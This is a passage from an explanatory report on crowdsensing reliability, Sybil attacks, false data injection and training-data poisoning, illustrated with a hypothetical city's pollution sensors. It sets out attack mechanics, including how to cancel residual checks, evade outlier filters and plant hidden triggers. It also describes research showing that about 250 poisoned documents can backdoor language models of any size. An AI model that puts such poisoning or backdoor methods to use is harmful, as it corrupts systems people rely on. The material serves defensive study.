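Next, the method updates its estimate of each source's reliability. Suppose the city is considering 50 possible fires, and their estimated probabilities add up to 10. One resident reported four of them, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. These add up to 2.6, so the expected number of true reports is 2.6 out of 4, which makes his estimated reliability 65%. His estimated chance of reporting a real fire is 2.6/10, or 0.26, and his estimated chance of reporting a false one is 1.4/40, or 0.035.

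He is therefore about 7.4 times more likely to report a true fire than a false one. The method uses this new ratio to recalculate the probability of each fire, then uses those probabilities to update every source again, repeating both steps until the estimates barely change. This procedure, called expectation maximisation, took fewer than ten rounds in one of the researchers' simulations. Most truth-discovery methods for data from mobile phones use it, according to the 2017 survey *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing*.

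Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated park with 1,500 places, a tenth of them littered, and assumed that 80% of visitors were reliable. Once enough people had visited, the method missed noticeably less litter than the alternatives. Simple voting was generally the least accurate.

They also collected more than 600,000 tweets from New York about Hurricane Irene in 2011, removed retweets and grouped the rest by shared words. The method then picked the most credible tweet of each hour. These picks covered all ten events the researchers had chosen from news reports. The test is less convincing than it sounds because eight days of tweets would give about 190 picks, and the researchers don't report how many of the others were false. Several of the matching tweets were also news headlines, so they show that the method can find news on Twitter, but not that it can confirm an event from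 independent witnesses.

Truth discovery also needs several reports from each person. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) warns that reliability estimates may be inaccurate for sources with only one or two. Some methods therefore calculate a confidence interval for each source's reliability. Another solution is to start with a cautious assumption. For example, the city could treat every new resident as having already made five true and five false reports. One confirmed report would then raise the resident's reliability to 6/11, or about 55%, instead of 100%.

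*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison, found that when there are very large numbers of sources, the probabilities in the 2012 method can shrink towards zero until the computer has to divide zero by zero.

The original method also can't use reports that nothing is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Analysis of Conflicting Observations in Social Sensing*, by Wang, Kaplan and Abdelzaher, extends it to sources that contradict each other, such as one resident who reports smoke and another who reports clear air.

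### Reports that copy one another

Wang, Kaplan and colleagues' 2012 method assumes that sources report independently. Suppose a second, equally reliable resident copies the first resident's report of a fire. If the city treats the copy as an independent report, it multiplies the odds by 8 again, giving odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 94%. The correct probability is still 67%, because the copy contains no new information.

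Often the city can't tell whether someone copied. If there is a 50% chance that the second resident repeats whatever the first one reports, and he otherwise decides for himself, the chance that he also reports a fire is:

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if the fire is real
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 if it is not

The ratio is only 1.33 instead of 8, so the second report raises the probability from 67% to 73%.

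Wang, Kaplan and colleagues suggest two ways to handle copying. The city could look for copies and keep only the original, or it could group sources that depend on one another and count each group as one source. The researchers removed retweets in the hurricane test for this reason, but separate tweets based on the same news story would have remained.

Social connections can help to identify people whose reports are not independent. *Using Social Network Information in Bayesian Truth Discovery* (2018) draws on communities within a social network to improve its estimates of the truth and of each person's typical mistakes. But people who know each other may also live near each other. If ten neighbours each see the same smoke, treating them as one source would discard independent observations.

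### One person posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent users or devices. Truth discovery is vulnerable because it uses agreement as a sign of reliability. If fifty fake accounts consistently agree with one another, the method may rate them as reliable and the honest residents who disagree as unreliable.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. In *Google Maps Hacks*, the text that accompanies the work, Ahlert (2020) explains that turning a green street red on the map can send drivers another way. Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Weckert borrowed or rented the phones. Others have since produced the same effect with as few as 20. The evidence is mainly Weckert's video and interview, and he did not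 measure how many drivers changed their route.

Weckert's phones were real and were moving slowly through the street, but the map was wrong because Google treated them as separate vehicles. The same mistake can happen without an attack. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam although there was hardly a car nearby. Google replied that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in some regions, and joked that it had not yet worked out how to recognise wagons (Android Authority, 2020).

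Other attacks need only simulated phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested this on Waze, a navigation app owned by Google that had about 50 million users in 2013. They used empty roads, mostly in the early morning, and stopped if a real user came near. One simulated vehicle was always enough to make an empty road look congested. On a busier road, simulated vehicles had to outnumber real ones because Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the majority. That rule helps when a few phones are faulty, but it also increases the influence of anyone who can create a majority.

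Simulated vehicles could create false jams, which could make Waze send a driver on a detour. These jams did not appear on Google Maps, but false accident reports did. The simulated vehicles could also follow real users and record where they went. Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016) reports that Waze introduced safeguards and said it knew of no such attacks on people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers said an update that April also cut the location data a typical user sent to Waze by a factor of about ten, but warned that simulated vehicles were still a problem.

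Some people also falsify locations for money. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) cites a 2025 news report about a Chinese crackdown on ride-hailing drivers who used fraud software.

### Attacks on reputation

A reputation system gives more weight to people whose earlier reports turned out to be right. Attackers can manipulate the reputations instead of the reports. They may praise one another to look reliable (ballot-stuffing) or give honest people poor ratings (bad-mouthing). Someone with a bad reputation may also rejoin under a new identity (whitewashing).

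Suppose 20 residents have confirmed Maria's reports and nobody has disputed them. If 30 fake accounts then mark her reports as false, her approval falls from 100% to 40%. The city can limit the damage by weighting each rating by the rater's reputation, so accounts with a reputation of zero have no effect.

Starting everyone at zero also removes the benefit of rejoining. If newcomers started at 0.5, a liar whose reputation had fallen to 0.1 would gain by opening a new account. But starting at zero means the city ignores genuine newcomers at first, including a resident who joins the app because her street is full of smoke.

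*RCoD* (2025) presents a reputation method that starts participants at zero and lowers their reputation faster than it raises it. This is meant to stop people from building a good reputation through long accurate reporting and then using it to spread false data. The researchers tested the method on a week of air-quality data from taxis in Beijing, after altering some participants' readings by 25 to 75%.

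On average, the method recognised 94% of honest participants but only 61% of malicious ones, so a trusted group can still contain many malicious participants. When 85 of the 145 participants were malicious, the method recognised 93% of the honest ones and classified 74% of all participants correctly, which implies that about 34 of the roughly 90 trusted participants were malicious.

The method failed when the number of malicious participants rose from 85 to 88, just over 60% of the total, recognising only 19 of the 57 honest participants. The test assumed that the attackers worked separately, and the researchers acknowledge that collusion can defeat the method. The 60% limit therefore does not apply to a Sybil attack, in which one person controls all the false accounts.

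### Detecting coordinated reports

When attackers work together, false reports that differ greatly from the truth do more damage but are easier to spot. Banerjee, Giannetsos and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off in *Unsupervised Learning for Trustworthy IoT*, using temperature data from a convention centre. Honest readings averaged 21 degrees, and the false ones, which made up 40% of the data, averaged 22.

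The classifiers found all the false reports in this test but also rejected some honest ones. A support vector machine rejected 3 of 20, and a neural network rejected 5. Accepting all the reports would have raised the average by only 0.4 degrees, so a system that needed just the average might have done better without the filter.

Banerjee and colleagues also simulated attackers who reported traffic speeds close to the true ones. When the average false speed differed from the honest average by less than 15%, accuracy fell to about 60% for most classifiers and below 40% for naive Bayes. Such small differences do little harm at first. But attackers can shift their reports gradually, like a drifting sensor, and if the system keeps retraining on data it has accepted, what it classifies as normal can shift too.

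Requiring proof of location makes it harder to create fake participants. Wang, Wang and colleagues propose that phones exchange a short-range radio signal to confirm that they have been near each other. In driving tests, the exchange worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Over several months, the confirmed meetings would form a network that starts from a few trusted places, such as cafés with known Wi-Fi. Simulated phones can't meet real ones, so they would have few links to the rest of the network.

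The researchers tested this in a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. When the attacker used one real phone to link the fakes to the network, the system ranked a random fake user as less trustworthy than a random real one more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to bring this down to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The defence makes a large attack harder but is less effective against a small one. Its success rate was 99% against a group of 100 fake users and 90% against a group of 20. On an empty road, one fake vehicle was enough to create a jam. Location proof would not have stopped Weckert either, because his phones were real and where they appeared to be.

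Another way to find fake vehicles is to look for several that follow nearly the same route. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026) report a 99% detection rate in areas with few vehicles and roadside receivers. They note that earlier methods often flagged honest vehicles whose routes overlapped. In the example city, forty passengers on the same bus might look like one attacker with forty phones. Treating them as one vehicle would be right for a traffic map, but the city should still accept each passenger's rating of the air.

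An honest user can also send a false location if someone interferes with the signals their phone uses to find its position. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* describes a detector that compares the phone's estimated position with its motion sensor readings and its distance from nearby transmitters. The detector can sometimes recover the correct position.

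### Checking reports against sensors

A physical sensor can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what people report. Suppose residents' reports have raised the probability of a fire to 67%, but the nearest particle sensor shows normal air, as it does 95% of the time when there is no fire. If the sensor is far away, it might also show normal air during half of all fires, so the probability falls only to 51%. If it is in the same street and misses just 5% of fires, the probability falls to 10%.

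Comparing reports with the nearest sensor helps least in the valley, which has no sensors. If the city rejected every report that conflicts with a distant sensor, it would lose its only information about the valley's smoke. Similarly, Wang, Wang and colleagues note that if Waze ignored all inconsistent reports, attackers could disable it by sending data that contradicts honest drivers' reports.

People can also influence the readings of sensors they carry. *RCoD* gives the example of someone holding an air sensor beside a burning cigarette. Security hardware can show that nobody changed the reading inside the device, but it can't detect the cigarette.

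### Reports written by machines

Language models make it easier to disguise coordinated reports. Removing retweets only filters out copies of the same post, but a program can describe an invented fire in 100 different ways and post each version from a different account at a different time. The city would need other evidence that the reports are independent, such as proof of location.

Machine-written answers already appear in data that researchers collect from people. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33 to 46% of the paid online workers in their study had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. These workers may only have wanted to save time, but if several used the same model, their answers were not independent.

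Common checks may not identify fully automated participants. Sean Westwood reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that an AI agent answering surveys passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and bots. His experiment did not measure how common automated accounts are or examine reports about traffic or pollution.

### When an unusual report is true

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a warning sign, which disadvantages honest people with unusual experiences. Suppose three valley residents report smoke on a cold night while 97 people elsewhere in the city report clean air. All 100 may be right, but if the city compares everyone with the overall majority, the valley residents lose reputation and their next reports count for even less.

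Comparing reports only with others from the same area and hour reduces this problem. *RCoD* gives more weight to people close to the source when it measures pollution, because pollution can change sharply over short distances. But it still compares people with participants it already trusts, and the valley may not have any. Location proof could also disadvantage residents who rarely pass another user of the app. Wang, Wang and colleagues' simulation provides little evidence about such people, because 99.9% of users in its initial network had connections.

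The city can estimate how many true reports it rejects by checking a random sample of the rejected reports. Suppose it rejects 200 smoke reports a month and sends staff with portable instruments to investigate a random 20 of them as soon as the reports arrive. If the staff find smoke in 4 cases, the city is probably rejecting about 40 true reports a month, although with such a small sample the number could be from about 11 to 87.

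## How does deliberate data poisoning work?

An attacker can poison training data by adding false data or altering existing data. In the example city, an attacker could use fake accounts to submit false reports, which would poison the forecaster if the city trained it on them. An attacker could also alter a sensor's readings or the database that stores them. Unlike a failing sensor, an attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage.

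### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the system and their power to change it, including the share of the training data they control. Three possible attackers in the city differ in all of these:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Share of readings |
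|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a factory near sensor 41 | Fewer alerts about the factory's smoke | Where the sensor is | One sensor | 1% |
| Vandal who has broken into the database | Useless forecasts everywhere | The stored data | Stored readings and labels | Up to 100% |
| Contractor who trains the model | A hidden way to suppress alerts | Everything | Data, labels and training | Up to 100% |

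Researchers often assume the attacker knows everything about the system in order to study the worst case. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it and design false examples that damage the substitute. The same examples often damage the real model too.

The share of readings an attacker controls can be misleading on its own. The factory owner controls only 1% of the city's readings, but that includes every reading from sensor 41.

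### Two nested problems

Poisoning combines two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training. Given the clean data D and the false examples P, the learner finds the parameters that fit both:

*parameters(P) = the values that minimise the training loss on D and P together*

The outer problem is the attacker's:

*best P = the allowed false examples that maximise the error of a model with parameters(P)*

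*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes deliberate data poisoning as an outer maximisation and an inner minimisation. The attacker must work within whatever limits they face, such as a database that rejects negative concentrations.

Suppose the forecaster is a straight line fitted to 100 examples in which each hour's pollution equals the previous hour's. The readings average 20 and have a variance of 100. An attacker can add one false example and wants a reading of 40 to produce a forecast below 38, the limit that switches the school ventilation. For each false example they could add, the attacker calculates the line the learner would fit.

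| False example | Slope of the line | Forecast after a reading of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 |
| 20, followed by 0 | 1 | 39.8 |
| 120, followed by 20 | 0.5 | 29.6 |

The second candidate works much better because its input is far from the average, where a single point can tilt the line. Its label can also be further off. After a reading of 20, a label can be at most 20 too low without going negative, but after a reading of 120, it can be 100 too low.

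An attacker targeting a neural network would in principle have to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate false example. Cinà and colleagues describe methods that instead calculate how a small change to a false example would affect the trained model's error, then adjust the example step by step. These calculations require a lot of computation for large networks, so many attacks use shortcuts.

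### From wrong labels to hidden triggers

In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels but doesn't change the inputs. Someone who labels photographs for the city could mark smoky ones as clear. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, this requires little knowledge of the model, but an attacker may have to flip a large share of the labels to ruin the model's overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues note that random flips can be far less effective than well-chosen ones. Experiments with random labelling errors may therefore understate the damage a skilled attacker could do with the same number of flips.

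Outlier insertion adds extreme values, such as a reading of 120 followed by one of 20. A few outliers can change a model substantially, but they are easy to spot. A rate-of-change rule with a limit of 50 would flag that drop of 100.

Other attackers make their false data look normal. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) demonstrates two versions of this method, using artificial and real industrial data, against neural networks that monitor industrial equipment for signs of an attack. Operators often retrain such detectors on recent data because the equipment's normal behaviour changes. An attacker who controls some of the sensors can add false signals to this data, so that the detector learns to accept them and misses a later attack.

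Suppose a detector accepts water levels within 5 centimetres of the average in its latest training data. If the attacker raises the reported level by another 4 centimetres before each retraining, the detector accepts each new reading. After five rounds, it treats a level that is 20 centimetres too high as normal.

Correctly labelled examples can mislead a model too. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, and it suits an attacker who can submit data but doesn't control the labels. One method exploits the fact that a neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, before classifying it. The attacker takes a photograph of clear sky and makes small changes to its pixels:

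*best change = the small change that minimises the distance between the features of the altered clear photograph and those of a chosen smoky photograph*

A person still sees clear sky and labels the photograph "clear". The network learns to associate these features with clear air, so it may also classify the chosen smoky photograph as clear. The method works best when the attacker knows how the network calculates its features and the city retrains only the last layer. If the city trains the whole network from scratch, the features change and the two photographs may no longer have similar features.

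Even unaltered readings could have a similar effect. If, for a year, the factory ran its furnace only when the wind blew the smoke away from sensor 41, the forecaster would learn that wind from the factory brings clean air. This stretches the definition of poisoning, because every reading and label is true.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Cinà and colleagues describe face-recognition experiments in which the triggers included sunglasses and earrings. In the city, the contractor could insert the sequence 11, 17, 11 into sensor 41's record many times, each time with a label of 5 for the whole district. If the sequence almost never occurs naturally, a flexible model could learn to forecast 5 when it appears without changing its other forecasts. Anyone who could make sensor 41 send that sequence could then suppress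 alerts for the district. NIST points out that the attacker needs some control over the data both during training and in use.

### General loss of accuracy and targeted error

An availability attack makes a model worse for everyone, until people can no longer rely on it. It need not change the model's predictions. Cinà and colleagues describe "sponge" poisoning, which slows a model down, and the extra computation could also shorten a device's battery life. An integrity attack causes particular errors and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

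NIST says that ordinary performance measures usually reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Suppose an attack makes the forecasts for the bus depot 40 micrograms too low in 50 smoky hours of the year. Averaged over the network's 876,000 hourly forecasts, the mean absolute error rises by only about 0.002 micrograms. The city could test the depot's smoky hours separately, but it would have to think of doing so before it knew about the attack.

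Even a general attack can escape notice if the city tests the model on readings that the attacker has also altered.

### False readings that agree with one another

False data injection is the deliberate insertion of false measurements into a data stream, whether or not a model is trained on it. Many systems check readings for consistency before using them, but Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* how an attacker can defeat such a check. If the operator stores false readings that pass the check, they can poison a model later trained on them.

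Grid operators estimate quantities that they don't measure directly from the readings of many meters. In a simplified, linear model of the grid, the readings are:

*z = Hx + e*

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the list of unknown quantities, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers showing how each measurement depends on each unknown quantity. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the measurements, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual measurements and the values expected from the estimate. The software raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

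Now the attacker picks any error c to introduce into the estimate and adds Hc to the measurements. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂*

The added terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before. This holds however large c is.

The smallest case has two sensors that measure the same quantity. H is then a column of two ones, and the estimate is the average of the two readings.

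| | Sensor A | Sensor B | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readings | 41 | 39 | 40 | 1 and −1 |
| Both raised by 5 | 46 | 44 | 45 | 1 and −1 |
| Only A raised by 5 | 46 | 39 | 42.5 | 3.5 and −3.5 |

Raising only one sensor's reading makes the two sensors disagree, but if the attacker raises both by 5, they agree as well as before and the estimate is 5 too high.

An attacker doesn't always have to change every meter's reading. Suppose two meters record 30 and 20 units of power entering a junction through separate cables, and a third meter records the total of 50. If the attacker changes the first reading to 35 and the total to 55, the readings still add up without any change to the second meter.

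Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. An attacker usually had to control only 10 meters in that grid to change one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. Four well-chosen meters were enough if the attacker would accept any undetected error. An attacker who could not choose the meters needed far more. With a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable attack was possible about 60% of the time in the largest grid, but only about 10% of the time in a smaller one.

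Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has demanding requirements. The attacker must know H, which power companies usually keep secret, although maps and satellite photographs reveal part of it. The attacker must also change several readings in exactly the right proportions. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) says that this generally takes a lot of coordination, although some grids have weak points where changing a few meters is enough. The exact cancellation also depends on the linear model, but the full equations for a grid are nonlinear.

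The same idea works against a fault detector that predicts one air sensor's reading from another's. If the estimate for sensor A rises by 0.8 for every unit increase in sensor B's reading, an attacker can raise B's reading by 10 and A's by 8 without changing the gap between A's reading and its estimate.

Some measurements need independent protection so that the attacker can't adjust them to match the others. Adding comparisons among sensors that the attacker controls would not help. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements", just enough to determine all the unknown quantities, is necessary and sufficient to detect attacks of the form Hc. In the two-sensor example, either sensor is a basic set. If the attacker can't change B, any significant change to A shows up as a disagreement between them.

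For the two cables, a basic set has two meters. Protecting only the first cable's meter would prevent a hidden error in that cable's value, but the attacker could still raise the second cable's reading and the total together. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) applies this kind of partial protection by looking for the cheapest set of meters that keeps chosen quantities safe.

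The city's two reference stations could serve as protected measurements, but they can't protect every street, because pollution at the depot has no fixed mathematical relationship to pollution at a station across town. If an attacker raised the readings of all the sensors around the depot by 5, the gap between those readings and the stations' could pass for a real difference in pollution.

### Poisoning models that detect intrusions

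In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (April 2026), Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues tested poisoning on models that look for attacks in the network traffic of connected devices. They used three datasets with over a million records each and four types of model. Two were ensembles of decision trees, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The others were a deep neural network and logistic regression, which separates classes with a weighted sum of the inputs.

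The researchers flipped labels, injected extreme values, added artificial outliers, and altered attack records to resemble normal traffic. Label flipping reduced accuracy the most, by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, while the tree ensembles lost less. This fits the earlier fall-detection experiment, where a random forest withstood wrong labels better than a neural network did.

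The effects of the other attacks depended more on the dataset. Disguising attacks as normal traffic sharply reduced the performance of logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023, but made little difference on the other two datasets. Artificial outliers generally did the least harm.

Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the data they poisoned, so the 40% loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how hard such an attack would be. A loss that large would be expected if half the labels were wrong, but alarming if only 2% were. They also didn't test targeted errors, clean-label attacks, backdoors, any defence or a live network. Their data describes network traffic rather than physical quantities such as temperature or pollution.

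Accuracy may also understate the damage. Before any poisoning, the random forest was 99.29% accurate on CICIoT2023, but its F1 score was only 74.24%. Poisoning could make a model like this miss more of the rare attacks while hardly changing its accuracy.

A model can look robust to poisoning because it has learned nothing useful. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped labels in a stream of IoT traffic from which models learned continuously. With 40% of the labels flipped, one ensemble's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 19.1%, while a single decision tree's stayed at 94.2%. However, the tree's precision and F1 score match those of a model that gives every record the most common label. Such a model would be 94.2% accurate if 94.2% of the records had that label, and flipping a minority of labels would not change its predictions.

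Researchers have also poisoned data from physical sensors. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments that flipped the activity labels on readings from wearable devices. It also describes research on attackers who take over some participants in a crowdsensing project and upload false readings through them.

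### Does the share or the number of false examples matter?

In the straight-line example, the effect of poisoning depends on the share of examples that are false. One false example among 101 halved the slope. If the city had 876,000 clean examples with the same average and variance, the attacker would need 8,760 copies of the false one to halve the slope, which is as many readings as one sensor produces in a year.

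Backdoors in language models behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training data. Larger models received more clean text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their data.

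The attack failed with 100 false documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught a model to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of false examples needed.

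A likely explanation is that the clean data contains almost nothing that contradicts the false examples. If the trigger appears 250 times and gibberish follows every time, adding a billion words without the trigger provides no counterexample. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. In the straight-line example, by contrast, every clean example pulls the slope back towards 1.

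Attacks on a particular group fall between these two cases. In experiments NIST describes, the number of false examples needed was small but proportional to the size of the group. If the depot has only 50 smoky hours in a year, roughly 50 false examples of clean air in similar conditions could compete with them, however many readings the other 99 sensors supply.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to the city's forecaster. There, 250 readings would be about 0.03% of the yearly record, or a little over ten days of data from one sensor. A straight-line model that uses only the latest reading could not learn a three-hour trigger, while a large neural network might learn one from fewer than 250 examples or need many more. Sensor data is also rounded, averaged and calibrated, any of which could blur a precise sequence, whereas text usually reaches a model with its wording intact.

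In their language-model experiments, Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. They found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors planted at the start would survive the full process that turns a raw model into a finished product.

### Documented incidents

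Cinà and colleagues argue that poisoning already happens in practice. Their best-known example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn language from its users but learned offensive statements. Chinese and Korean chatbots had similar problems. In another case, extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" so that the pictures would appear in Google's image search.

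These incidents show that groups of people will supply false or abusive data when a system accepts it from anyone. They are weaker evidence for the more technical attacks, because none of them required solving a nested optimisation problem or planting a hidden trigger, and an image can appear under the wrong search term without changing a trained model's parameters. They also involve data from people rather than physical sensors.

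People can have an obvious financial motive to tamper with physical measurements. Liu and colleagues mention an online video that taught people to manipulate their electricity meters to reduce their bills. If a power company used the resulting readings as examples of honest customers, these customers could accidentally poison its theft detector, training it to accept such readings.

### How practical is the threat?

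Poisoning is worth taking seriously partly because it can be easy to supply data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. Even a small part of that would exceed the share in the 250-document experiment. Anand (2026) adds in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred false files can easily escape notice in such large and varied collections. Connected devices give attackers a different way to supply data, because operators often retrain on whatever the devices have recently sent. In an industry survey cited by Cinà and colleagues, poisoning was companies' largest security concern about machine learning, although the survey measured concern rather than actual attacks.

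Poisoning may be less of a threat in practice than in the laboratory, where many attacks give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Some assume that the attacker knows everything about the model or controls a large part of its training data. Cinà and colleagues think it remains unclear whether attackers could seriously reduce the overall accuracy of deep neural networks in practice. An attacker must also get the false data past any filters and wait for the operator to retrain the model. Someone who already controls a sensor may find it easier to send one false reading when it matters.

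Poisoning is worth the extra effort when attackers want an effect that lasts after they lose access or reaches beyond the sensors they control. The factory owner could tamper with sensor 41 for one winter and benefit until the city retrained its forecaster on untampered readings. The vandal has less reason to wait for poisoning to take effect, since deleting the database would stop the forecasts at once.

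Few attacks have been documented, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare. A successful targeted attack leaves the usual test scores almost unchanged, so it attracts less attention than a general loss of accuracy. Its traces can also look like an ordinary fault. If sensor 41 starts reading a fifth too low, the cause could be age, dirt or interference by the factory owner, and the city may never find out which if a technician just replaces the sensor.

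## Which defences against poisoned data work?

Every defence against poisoned data depends on something the attacker doesn't control. A filter needs a reliable description of normal data. Other defences need a few trusted readings, an honest majority, or a limit on how many examples or devices one attacker can influence. A defence that does very well in an experiment designed to meet its assumption can therefore fail in a city where nobody can guarantee that assumption.

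### Filtering out unusual examples

The simplest defence removes outliers before training, much as a fault detector flags readings far from an expected value. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. One discards examples far from their class average, another discards examples far from their five nearest neighbours, and a third trains a model on all the data and discards the examples it fits worst.

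The filters stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried, because nobody had designed those attacks to evade a filter. The researchers then designed new attacks, assuming the attacker knows the filter. Despite the filters, adding only 3% false data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

Each filter has a weakness. Six identical false examples pass the nearest-neighbour filter because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. To pass the class-average filter, the attacker adds a condition to the usual optimisation problem that keeps every false example within the permitted distance. The third filter can fail because a model trained on the false examples may fit them well.

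Adding one false example, a reading of 120 followed by 20, halved the slope of the earlier straight-line forecaster, which was trained on 100 clean examples. Suppose the city now rejects readings above 50, which is three standard deviations above the average of 20. The attacker can use a reading of 50 followed by 20 instead, but needs 13 copies to halve the slope. The filter may therefore stop someone who can submit only a few readings, but not someone who controls a whole sensor.

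Koh and colleagues made the attack much easier by using linear models and assuming that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The factory owner near sensor 41 would know much less, so a simple filter might catch the poisoned data.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

A defence can instead judge each training example by its effect on a model. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this method, called reject on negative impact, to protect SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from its users' messages. In the attack they studied, the attacker sent emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. SpamBayes learned that these emails were spam and then treated ordinary words as signs of spam. About 100 such emails among 10,000 training messages made the filter practically useless.

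The defence tests each new email before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages from an existing collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Compare how many test messages each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with five different draws, and reject the new email if the average loss is too large.

Each dictionary email caused SpamBayes to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more errors. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The small training sets help because a single email has a measurable effect among 21 but might not among 10,000.

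The method failed against targeted attacks. In one scenario, a company sends spam containing a competitor's names and products so that the filter later blocks the competitor's bid. The damage appears only when the bid arrives, and none of the 50 test messages resembles that bid.

The example city could use its reference stations to test whether adding a sensor's data makes forecasts worse. This might catch a vandal who scrambles readings everywhere, but not the factory owner, whose false readings affect only the forecasts for the depot. The reference data must also be clean, since the city uses it to judge the data from other sensors.

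### Fitting the examples with the smallest errors

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduces TRIM, a defence for linear regression that needs no trusted examples. It does need more clean examples than false ones, and someone must specify how many are false. If 13 of 113 examples are false, TRIM fits a line to a random 100, calculates the line's error on all 113, and keeps the 100 with the smallest errors. It then fits a new line to those 100 and repeats the selection and fitting until the total error stops changing.

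TRIM can defeat the attack that got past the city's filter. A simplified version starts with a line fitted to all 113 examples. The 13 false examples pull the line towards them, so it misses them by only about 13 micrograms, while it misses a real example with a reading of 45 by about 14. TRIM discards that real example and 12 of the false ones. With one false example left, the next line is almost correct. It misses the false example by about 27 and the real ones by less than 3, so TRIM now discards all 13 false examples and takes back the real one.

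Real pollution data is much noisier than this example, which makes false records harder to spot. But TRIM did well on records of medicine doses, loans and house prices with up to 20% false data. Without TRIM, the strongest attacks raised the mean squared error to as much as 155 times its normal level. With TRIM, the error was usually within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. In the most favourable comparison, TRIM's error was 71 times lower than that of reject on negative impact.

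Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If there are α false examples for every clean one, the best solution to TRIM's problem satisfies:

*error on a share 1 − α of the clean examples ≤ normal error / (1 − α)*

With one false example for every five clean ones, α is 0.2 and the error can be at most 25% higher than normal. However, TRIM may stop before it finds the best solution. The limit also doesn't cover all the clean examples. With 1,000 clean examples and 40 false ones, it leaves out 40 of the clean ones, which could be the smoky hours that matter most for alerts.

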